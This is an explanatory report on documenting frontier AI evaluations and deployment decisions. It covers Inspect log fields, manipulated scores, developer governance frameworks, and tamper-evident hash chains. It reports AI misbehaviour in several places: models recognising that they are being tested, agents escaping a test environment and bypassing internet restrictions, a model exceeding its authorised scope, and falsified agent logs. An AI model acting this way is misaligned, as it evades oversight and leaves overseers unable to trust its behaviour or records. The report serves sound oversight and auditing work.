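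The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect automatically logs every evaluation, so its logs are a good guide to how much of the record a developer can get with little effort. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields in these logs. Inspect calls an evaluation a "task" and each item in it a "sample", so the network example would be one task with 200 samples.

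| Part of the log | What it contains | Use in the network example |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Started, success, cancelled or error | Tells a reader whether the run finished |
| `eval` | Date, task version, dataset, model name, limits on time and length, versions of the code and software | Identifies the test and most of its settings |
| `plan` | The steps the software followed and the model's settings | Identifies the agent program |
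| `samples` | For each item: the input, correct answer, messages, output, scores, errors, retries and any limit that stopped it | Holds the 200 transcripts and the nine crashes |
| `results` | Numbers of planned and completed samples, with the overall scores | Gives the 15.5% |
| `stats` | Start and end times and the amount of text processed | Helps a reader check how much effort went in |
| `config_updates` | Settings changed during the run, with the author, time and reason | Reveals a time limit that someone raised halfway through |
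| `log_updates` | Later edits to labels and notes, with the author, time and reason | Reveals a label that someone added after the run |
| `invalidated` | Whether anyone has marked a sample as invalid | Warns a reader to look for the reason |

Inspect normally stops a run at the first crash. Testers have to change a setting to let it continue, and the log records that setting too. They can deal with the crashed samples afterwards. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes an "exclude" command, which removes samples from the calculation and would give 31 of 191. A "zero" command gives a sample the score of an agent that did nothing, which here is a failure, so the result would be 31 of 200. A retry runs the crashed samples again and replaces either treatment, which could raise the result to as much as 40 of 200. A tester can therefore produce any of the three scores in the earlier table with a few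 commands.

Inspect preserves the history of an evaluation fairly well. Its exclude and zero commands save the earlier score, who changed it and why. UK AISI's *Log Files*, a guide to the format, explains that anyone correcting a score by hand can record the same details, for example after finding a bug in an automatic grader. A retry creates a new file and leaves the old one unchanged. However, a developer that later deleted old files to save space could lose the evidence that the tools had crashed.

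Inspect's log has no dedicated field for the threshold, the permitted exclusions or the person who reviewed the result. Staff can record all of these in the log's free-form notes, and UK AISI's guide includes an example with a reviewer's name, but Inspect doesn't require this. A developer could easily have a complete log of 200 attempts and no evidence of what score it had considered dangerous.

Some technical details in Inspect's logs can also be incomplete. By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for calls that end in errors, although testers can set it to save every exchange. It also records which version of the code the testers used and whether they had made changes that weren't saved to the project's history, but a reader can't recover those changes from the version number alone.

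Inspect itself can have faults. UK AISI's list of recent fixes includes one for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording and another for a function that missed some samples when reading a log back. An auditor can use the software versions listed in each log to check whether a known fault affected the run.

The edit history is only as trustworthy as the file that holds it. The exclude and zero commands rewrite the log in place, and anyone with permission to save the file can also change it without using those commands. A later section explains how to expose such changes.

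### After the run

The results should include the number of runs, the score from each and an uncertainty interval. In the network example, the interval accounts for luck in which tasks the agent passed, but not for a faulty grader or weak elicitation. A narrow interval therefore does not show that the score was measured well.

Testers should then list every departure from the plan, including those that did not affect the score. For example, a tester might write, "We ran task 88 three times instead of two because the building lost power. All three attempts failed." If testers report only the departures that changed the score, readers cannot tell how closely they followed the plan overall.

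A reviewer's name is of little use in a record without a description of what the reviewer examined and what power they had, since a reviewer may have read all 200 transcripts or only glanced at a chart. For example, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this to be a check for confidential information and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of it. METR also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

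The record should also include any disagreements about what the results mean and how long the reviewers had to consider the results before release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, includes both in its checklist. A record of the review time would have been valuable evidence for one side or the other in the Carrier lawsuit.

### Four common failures

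A developer may test one version of a model and release another. Suppose it runs a network test in March, keeps training the model until April, and cites the March score in the launch announcement. An auditor can catch this if the evaluation and release records both contain an identifier calculated from the model's weights, because even slight further training would change it. If the records contain only the product's name, the auditor can't tell the two versions apart. A service may also pass a request to a substitute model during a test run. Inspect has a field for these substitutions, so testers can check whether the intended model handled every request.

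Reporting only the best or worst run is harder to detect. Suppose a model has an 18% chance of passing each of the 200 tasks, and the developer runs the test five times. The lowest score will typically be about 15% and the highest about 21%. A developer that wants to release the model could publish only the lowest score and stay well below its threshold without falsifying anything. Inspect gives each run a unique identifier, but a reader who sees only one file can't tell from its identifier that the other four exist. The developer should therefore keep a list of every run it starts, which an auditor can compare with the bills for computing time.

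Faulty automatic grading can move a score just as far. Developers often use another AI model to grade answers because there are too many for people to read. In the network example, a grader might fail the agent for putting the contents of the secret file in the wrong format. Suppose a human reviewer checks 40 of the 160 failures that did not involve a crash and finds that three should have been passes. If the rest have the same error rate, the grader wrongly failed about 12 attempts, and the true score is about 43 of 200, or 21.5%. That estimate is rough because it rests on three errors, and the reviewer would also need to check the 31 passes. Still, it is a good reason to regrade every attempt before anyone relies on the 15.5% score. The testers need the grader, its instructions and its verdict on every attempt to do this.

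The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Testers can look for this first in the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI let METR access. In the network example, the agent might write that the computers have suspiciously tidy names and are probably part of an exercise. Testers can count such remarks, compare the attempts that contain them with those that don't, and repeat the test on a more realistic network. If the agent behaves worse when the network looks real, its good behaviour in the original test is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

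A transcript without such remarks does not prove that the model was unaware. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. It said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle it.

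### What published reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully or partly covered 16 of the 23 applicable items, and none covered the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

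The companies also omitted different information from their virology test results. Google DeepMind gave intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources to Google DeepMind's six chemical and biological tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Readers of Google DeepMind's original report would have learned that the model was better than earlier Gemini models, but not that it rivalled specialists.

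Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, most of them from general tests of ability. They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring method, and looked for the few basic settings needed to repeat each one, such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. For tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were missing every time.

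In 180 cases, a developer and an independent group had both reported a result for the same model and test. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the independent reports included an average of 16.6% of them. The omissions matter because these settings might explain why two groups get different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of results that allowed a comparison between organisations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit.

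Some details may have been in the original reports but been lost when other websites copied the scores. Developers may also hold much of this information privately. Programs such as Inspect automatically save the temperature and the agent's limits, so a company that uses one probably has them on file even if it never publishes them. But no program automatically writes a plan before the test. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for every test in their collection.

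## Recording a decision to deploy, restrict or withhold a model

After a test, the developer has to decide whether to release the model to customers now, later or never. In the network example, the score of 15.5% was below the 20% threshold, but the nine crashes left room for doubt. Readers need a decision record to know how much of the test evidence reached the person in charge and how that person interpreted it.

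### How leading developers decide

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, staff experts write an assessment called a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out how the company reviews and uses this report. The experts ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board.

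The board and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an exception for decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create. In the current policy, if that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The record should show whether the argument played a major role, because this determines who had the authority to decide. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls about what the policy means, would probably make this one too, and is also one of the two people whose authority is in question.

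Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company must document the report and what it found. An employee who thinks the company followed the policy but still made a bad decision can comment on the draft, which is a weaker channel.

OpenAI's advisers are a group of its own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend anything from approving deployment to further tests or stronger protections. Because the leadership can overrule the group, a useful record has to contain both the recommendation and the leadership's response.

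OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, gives more detail about what the company records. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This documentation covers much of what belongs in a decision record.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached one of the framework's capability thresholds could go on general release only after the appropriate corporate body had judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a committee decides, readers of the record also need to know who attended and how each person voted.

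The rules change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November, OpenAI described a process that uses safety cases to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Someone who judges a March decision by December's rules may wrongly find a breach or miss a real one.

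### What to write down

The record should start with a question that identifies the checkpoint, the people who would get access and the date. "Should we launch?" is too vague, because someone could later apply a yes to a different checkpoint or a much larger group of users. The record should then list the options, so that a reader can tell whether the decision-makers considered anything between a full release and no release, such as limiting the model to customers they had already vetted.

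The evidence entry lists the documents the decision-makers had when they decided, with the version and arrival time of each. It should also list unfinished tests. This protects the company from being blamed for ignoring a result that came in a week later, and prevents an executive from claiming to have relied on that result. The arrival times also show whether the decision-makers had time to read the documents. A chief executive who received a 200-page report an hour before the meeting, for example, probably didn't read all of it.

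The record needs the exact wording and version number of the rule the company applied. "We followed our framework" is not enough for a reader to check the company's reasoning, because two frameworks from the same company can define harm differently. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says its governance framework applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

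The developer records departures from the rule in a separate entry, with the reason for each. It may have a good reason to break its own rule, for example if a required test turns out to be faulty. If it writes down the reason that day, an auditor can tell a deliberate exception from an oversight and count the exceptions over a year.

The person who objects should write the objection, because a summary such as "Some concerns were raised about cyber risk" could describe a quibble about wording or a warning that the model should not ship. If the model later causes harm, the objection helps establish whether the decision-maker knew of that danger and had an answer to it. If nobody objected, the record should list the people who had the chance to, since a lack of objections means more if the engineers who ran the test were asked than if only executives were.

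A condition is a task that somebody must do or a limit that must stay in place, so it needs an owner and, where possible, a deadline. An auditor can then check whether the task was done or the limit kept. A reopening event is one that would make the company reconsider its decision, such as a new test result, a successful attack on the filters or further training. If the company writes the event down in advance, it is harder for the company to dismiss it later, and the auditor can look for cases where the event occurred and the company did nothing.

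The last entries are the name of the person who made the decision and the time they made it. Even if a committee voted, one person should be answerable for carrying out the result. The time matters because evidence can arrive, and a launch can begin, within hours of the decision. A record dated the morning after the launch is a justification, even if sincere, and readers should treat it as cautiously as a doctor's late entry in a patient's chart.

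### A weak record and a strong one

Suppose the developer in the network example calls its model Heron and plans to release it to all paying customers on 12 March 2027. The developer's framework requires a stronger filter if the score is 20% or more. Two days before the launch, the chief executive meets the test team. The table shows two records the developer might keep of that meeting.

| Entry | Weak record | Strong record |
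|---|---|---|
| Question | Heron launch | Should checkpoint heron-0302 go to all paying customers on 12 March? |
| Options | Launch | A: open to everyone on 12 March. B: open to 40 security companies we have already vetted. C: give nobody access until we have rerun the crashed tasks. |
| Evidence | Cyber tests passed | Network test report, version 3, received 8 March, 09:10. 31 of 200 tasks passed (15.5%; 95% interval 11.1% to 21.2%). Nine failures were tool crashes, not yet rerun. |
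| Rule | In line with our safety framework | Framework 4.2, section 3: "A score of 20% or more requires the stronger filter before any outside access." We use the score itself, not the top of the interval, so the rule permits all three options. |
| Departures | None | Section 6 gives reviewers five working days with the report. They had two, because we had already announced 12 March. |
| Objections | Concerns were raised and addressed | Tomas Berg, test engineer: "Some tools crashed while the agent was copying files out, so those may have been its best attempts. If it passes all nine, we're at 20%. I can rerun them by 16 March. Don't open it to everyone before then." |
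| Decision and reasons | Approved | B. Nine passes are unlikely, but Berg's point about the copying is plausible. We know the 40 companies and can cut them off within minutes. A short delay for other customers costs us little. |
| Conditions | Appropriate safeguards | Berg reruns the nine tasks by 16 March and keeps both sets of transcripts. Mei Sato, head of security, checks the companies' use of Heron every day. |
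| Reopen if | We will continue to monitor | The score reaches 20%; a company uses Heron on a network without permission; we train the model further. Wider access needs a new record. |
| Decider and time | Leadership, March | Ruth Hallam, chief executive, 10 March 2027, 16:40 |

Suppose a criminal uses Heron in April to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyer can learn from the weak record that leaders approved a launch in March and that someone was worried, but not who these people were or what the worry was. With the strong record, she can check for specific documents. Berg should have the results of nine reruns, Sato should have daily notes, and if the criminal was an ordinary customer, a second record should explain why Hallam widened access.

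The strong record lets a critic dispute Hallam's actual reasons, but it doesn't show that Hallam was right. A critic could argue that an interval reaching 21.2% called for the stronger filter and that the framework's rule was too lenient. The entry most likely to embarrass the company is the admission that reviewers lost three days because of a launch date. Whoever wrote the weak record would be strongly tempted to write "None" there.

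### Minutes or a summary

A verbatim transcript is hard to slant, and software can produce one cheaply. However, people who know they are being transcribed may settle the matter privately beforehand, especially if they fear that a court will later read their objections. A transcript can also fail to show why a decision was made. After two hours of discussion, the chief executive may say only "Fine, let's do the second one", and a reader has to guess which arguments persuaded her.

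A summary can give the reasons for a decision in a page, but its author usually works for the person who made the decision. The best compromise is probably a summary that gives the reasons and quotes objections word for word. Everyone present should have a day to correct it. If two people remember the discussion differently, the record should include both versions. The developer should also keep the messages and documents that the summary mentions, so that an auditor can check the summary against them.

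Anthropic's procedure has a similar safeguard. Drafters of a Risk Report may revise it in response to colleagues' comments, but the comments also go to the chief executive and later to the board. Both therefore receive a serious criticism even if the drafters responded to it by softening only one sentence.

### A record for each change in access

Developers often release a powerful model in stages. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes opening access first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. A single record for "the release of Astra" would combine decisions with very different risks.

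Developers should therefore make a new record whenever they give a model to a substantially larger group, unlock a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. Later records can be short. In the Heron example, the second record might refer to the first, give the results of the nine reruns and explain why Hallam now thinks wider access is safe. In an emergency, staff should cut off access first and write the record within a day.

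Anthropic's Risk Reports can't replace these records, because the company publishes one every three to six months and not with each new model. It does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. These documents explain to the public how the company views its risks, but a reader could have trouble working out from them what the chief executive knew at a particular time.

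### Internal use

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both cover some internal use of models. Anthropic's reports cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, including at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's governance framework applies to internal use "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

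Anthropic will also review certain past decisions to use models internally, including how it made them and whether they still seem reasonable in light of new information. These reviews are a good idea, but the reviewers will know how things turned out. They will need a record from before the model went into use to separate what the company should have known from what it learned later.

A rule that requires records only from internal deployment onward may still start too late, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment. According to CBS News, California alleges that before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping that environment, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. If employees saw such signs and carried on, someone decided to continue, even if nobody treated it as a decision. Records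 from those weeks would support the company's defence if employees saw nothing unusual.

Holding a meeting for every training run would be excessive. A developer could instead require a record for the first run in which a new model gets tools and could cause damage outside the company if the barriers containing it failed. The record might list, in four lines, what the model can reach, what is supposed to stop it from going further, who checked this, and what would make staff halt the run.

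### Decisions not to release

OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification when the company accepts a model's risks. When the company rejects those risks, the framework bars it from deploying the model without further safeguards but does not require a written justification. A developer can easily end up with detailed records on every model it released and almost none on those it held back.

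A record of a decision to withhold a model is valuable because it is the best evidence that a safety framework can stop a release. Reviewers re-examining a model that was released can also use the withheld one as a comparison case. Without a record, a company may gradually abandon its decision as rivals launch similar models and the sales team keeps asking, until nobody remembers what was supposed to change before release. If the company recorded a condition such as "no release until the model stays within its permissions in 500 consecutive trials", it can still change its mind, but it will have to explain why it no longer needs the 500 trials.

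Developers will abandon many models for reasons other than safety, such as cost or poor quality, and these decisions don't need a safety record. If safety was one of several reasons, the developer should record how much it mattered, because companies have an incentive to attribute a decision to safety when they made it mainly for commercial reasons.

### What outsiders could establish in past cases

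Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy is a modest example of useful records. In October 2024, the company compared its conduct with the original version of the policy and published a list of shortfalls, which is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason in writing before it answered. Anthropic said its internal report on the model's capabilities had disclosed these limitations, so its staff had apparently recorded them as part of the assessment.

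The deadline breach is easy to verify from two dates. Anthropic's claim that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk is a judgement, and outsiders would need the test records to assess it. The company responded partly by extending the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but anyone who applied the new policy to the old evaluation would find it comfortably on time, so the record has to include the rule in force at the time.

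OpenAI's early disputes are harder to resolve. The clearance that Mira Murati said Altman had wrongly described to her dates from before November 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the company's first preparedness framework, which established the Safety Advisory Group, to 18 December 2023. Readers therefore can't judge the earlier approvals by that framework's rules and have to rely on whatever the previous safety board, the lawyers and the executives wrote to one another at the time.

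By 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to halting further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms, and began releasing it two days later.

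Those dates do not establish when the rule on halting development took effect. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Under that approach, the rule applied to Astra by 7 August at the latest, and any continued work complied with it only if OpenAI had already specified the necessary safeguards. On a narrower reading, the rule applied only from the formal finding on 1 September. To settle this, an auditor would need the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the leadership's response and the date OpenAI specified the safeguards. The auditor would also need to know which version of the framework governed the release, because Constantin reported in mid-August that it was being rewritten.

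The public first learned from the press that OpenAI had decided to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The press report gives a reason for the decision, but "shelved" could mean a delay of weeks or the end of the model. A reader could tell which from a reopening event in the company's record.

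Press reports also disagreed about why OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that same month. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an agent that evaded restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI's November account, as IT之家 describes it, supports the second version and says the pause lasted 11 days.

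Both explanations could be partly true, since a company already worried by the summer's incidents might react more strongly to another one. OpenAI's account is better evidence than a journalist's inference, but the company wrote it for the public two months later. A note written on the day of the pause, recording the question, the evidence and the name of the person who ordered the pause, would be better evidence than either.

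## Making changes and gaps in the record detectable

A note about OpenAI's September pause, dated the day it happened, would be strong evidence only if a reader could tell that nobody had rewritten it later. Cryptography can easily expose such rewriting, but it cannot show that an entry was true when written or that staff recorded everything that happened. Developers need other measures for those problems.

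### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whether the file holds one word or an entire model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An auditor who keeps only the hash of a test report can therefore check years later whether a copy of the report is identical to the original.

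A hash chain links the entries in a log. The logging program calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

Suppose testers run the network test on Heron four times, and the agent passes 31, 42, 35 and 37 of the 200 tasks. In a toy version of the chain, each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 0, the first hash is 31, and the second is 59 because 31 × 7 + 42 = 259. Somebody later changes the 42 to 32 because 42 passes is 21%, which is above the developer's 20% threshold.

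| Run | Original score | Original hash | Altered score | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 42 | 59 | 32 | 49 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 | 35 | 78 |
| 4 | 37 | 73 | 37 | 83 |

An auditor who wrote down the final hash, 73, will notice that the altered log gives 83. The toy version is easy to cheat, since also changing the last score to 27 brings the final hash back to 73. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second change that cancels out the first.

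### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, an auditor normally needs every entry, or at least every hash, which is awkward if the log has a million entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, is left.

The four runs can illustrate this too. Treat each score as its own hash, and combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits:

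```
          95
        /    \
      59      82
     /  \    /  \
    31  42  35  37
```

Suppose the auditor holds only the root, 95, and the developer wants to prove that run 3 is in the log with a score of 35. The developer supplies an inclusion proof, here the hashes 37 and 59. The auditor combines 35 with 37 to get 82, then 59 with 82 to get 95, which matches the root. In a real tree, the 37 would be a hash of run 4's entry and would not reveal the run's score.

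Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 33.6 million bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the auditor recorded the root after two runs, when it was 59. After four runs, the developer supplies the hash 82, and the auditor combines 59 with 82 to get the new root, 95. If the developer had changed the second score to 32 in the meantime, the new root would be 25, and with a real hash function the developer could not find a proof from 59 to 25. An inclusion proof alone would not reveal the change, because the developer could build a valid one for any entry in the altered log.

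### Why the latest hash has to leave the company

If the developer keeps the only copy of the chain, it can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it, and the new chain will pass every check. Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *AuditWeave*, which describes a small logging program. In a test, the program detected all 2,000 edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings, but none of those changes included rebuilding the chain. At the speed Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 entries, rebuilding the whole chain would take about four seconds.

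The developer can fix this by giving the latest hash to somebody outside the company who will keep it. It could email the hash to its auditor every evening. It could also send the hash to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signature. Neither recipient learns what the log contains. A timestamp proves that the log existed by a certain time, but somebody could still have written a false entry before then.

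A dishonest developer might maintain two versions of the log, get timestamps for both, and later present the more flattering one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this kind of fork. Hash chains and Merkle trees caught none of the forks, because each version was consistent with itself. The researchers caught every fork by comparing the logs with roots they had published on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An auditor could serve the same purpose as the blockchain by accepting only one hash for each period.

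Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral body to trust. They accept that a timestamp authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have. An AI developer with a regulator and a regular auditor will usually have agreed on such a body.

Log entries made since a hash was last sent to an outside party can still be rewritten without detection, so a developer should send one when a test ends and again just before the meeting about release. It must also keep the log itself, because without the files the hash proves only that a log once existed.

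### Certificate Transparency

The web has used this approach on a huge scale for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document that confirms the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one issues a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

Certificate Transparency exposes wrongly issued certificates by putting certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the second version of the system. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp promising to include the certificate within a fixed time. Monitors download the new entries, recalculate the tree's root and look for certificates that nobody should have issued. Browsers can refuse any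 certificate without a signed timestamp, which gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue.

Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log. Users would have to compare the roots they received to detect this, and the specification doesn't define a way to compare them.

A transparent log is also useless if nobody reads it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's own IP addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only around the start of September 2025. It runs transparency logs itself, but its alert system missed the certificates, according to an admission quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority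 issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. An AI developer that publishes hashes therefore needs a named outsider whose job is to check them.

The checks that catch fraud can also make a small accidental error permanent. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found that a single bit had flipped in the Yeti2022 log, in the hash of one entry out of more than 65 million. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that repairing the log would have required finding data that matched the damaged hash, which is currently considered infeasible. A developer should keep separate copies of its log and check them often, so that it can prove such an error was accidental.

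### What it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record one agent action with all their protections, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each record took 512 bytes instead of 272. If the agent in the network test took 100 steps on each of its 200 tasks, sealing the whole run would take about a second of computing time and 10 megabytes of storage. They project that publishing the roots for 100,000 actions, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

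Protecting the record against a crash can slow a busy system much more. A program may report that it has saved an entry while the entry is still in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), a test program handled about 27,193 requests a second when it didn't wait for permanent storage, and about 242 when it waited for each entry to be stored. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

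These figures come from single computers and mostly artificial workloads. Beshane also concedes that an earlier paper on the same system made performance claims that its released software could not reproduce. But a model often takes several seconds to answer, so a developer could tolerate a 16-millisecond delay for each record, even if the true delay were ten times longer. The delay would be a problem for a service with millions of users, which is another reason to treat evaluation records separately from operating logs.

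### Rules for stockbrokers and drug makers

Regulators in older industries have mostly relied on controls over storage and software. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stockbrokers must keep many of their records for three or six years. For decades, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original record after any change or deletion.

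The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, which covers drug makers and others it regulates. Their software must also keep an audit trail, and changes must not hide the earlier information. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the signature's meaning, such as approval or authorship. Companies must also validate their systems by testing whether the software works reliably and can reveal altered records. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not strictly enforce some of these requirements, including parts of the validation and audit trail rules, although companies still had to meet its other record-keeping rules.

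The table compares what happens under each approach when a tester corrects a score from 14 to 41.

| Approach | Effect of the correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unalterable storage | The 14 stays, and the 41 goes into a new entry | Someone may copy a doctored set of files to a new device and discard the old one |
| SEC audit trail | The record can change, but the broker must be able to restore the 14 | Whoever controls the software may be able to change the trail |
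| FDA audit trail | The software logs the change and leaves the 14 readable | The same |
| Hash chain with the latest hash held outside | The 41 goes into a new entry; overwriting the 14 breaks the match with the outside hash | It exposes a change but cannot restore the lost figure |

A developer should probably combine these approaches, because unalterable storage protects the files and the outside hash shows whether someone has swapped them. For sensitive material, the log can hold a hash of each file instead of the file, which also makes it easier to delete personal data later.

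### False entries

A hash chain detects changes made to a record after it is written, so a record that was false from the start can still pass verification. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs an AI agent and records what it did. They made one such program falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out something the model had written in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

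Careful reading was not much help either. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 other records and asked three AI models to judge whether anyone had tampered with them. Two models caught about half the changes. The third caught 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records. Panels of three human readers caught 37% by majority vote.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm false entries can do when courts trust computer records. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Faults in the software made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those prosecuted by other authorities.

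One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, but in 2010 a court sent her to prison for stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant at the time. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster could hardly produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that faults in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely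 without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

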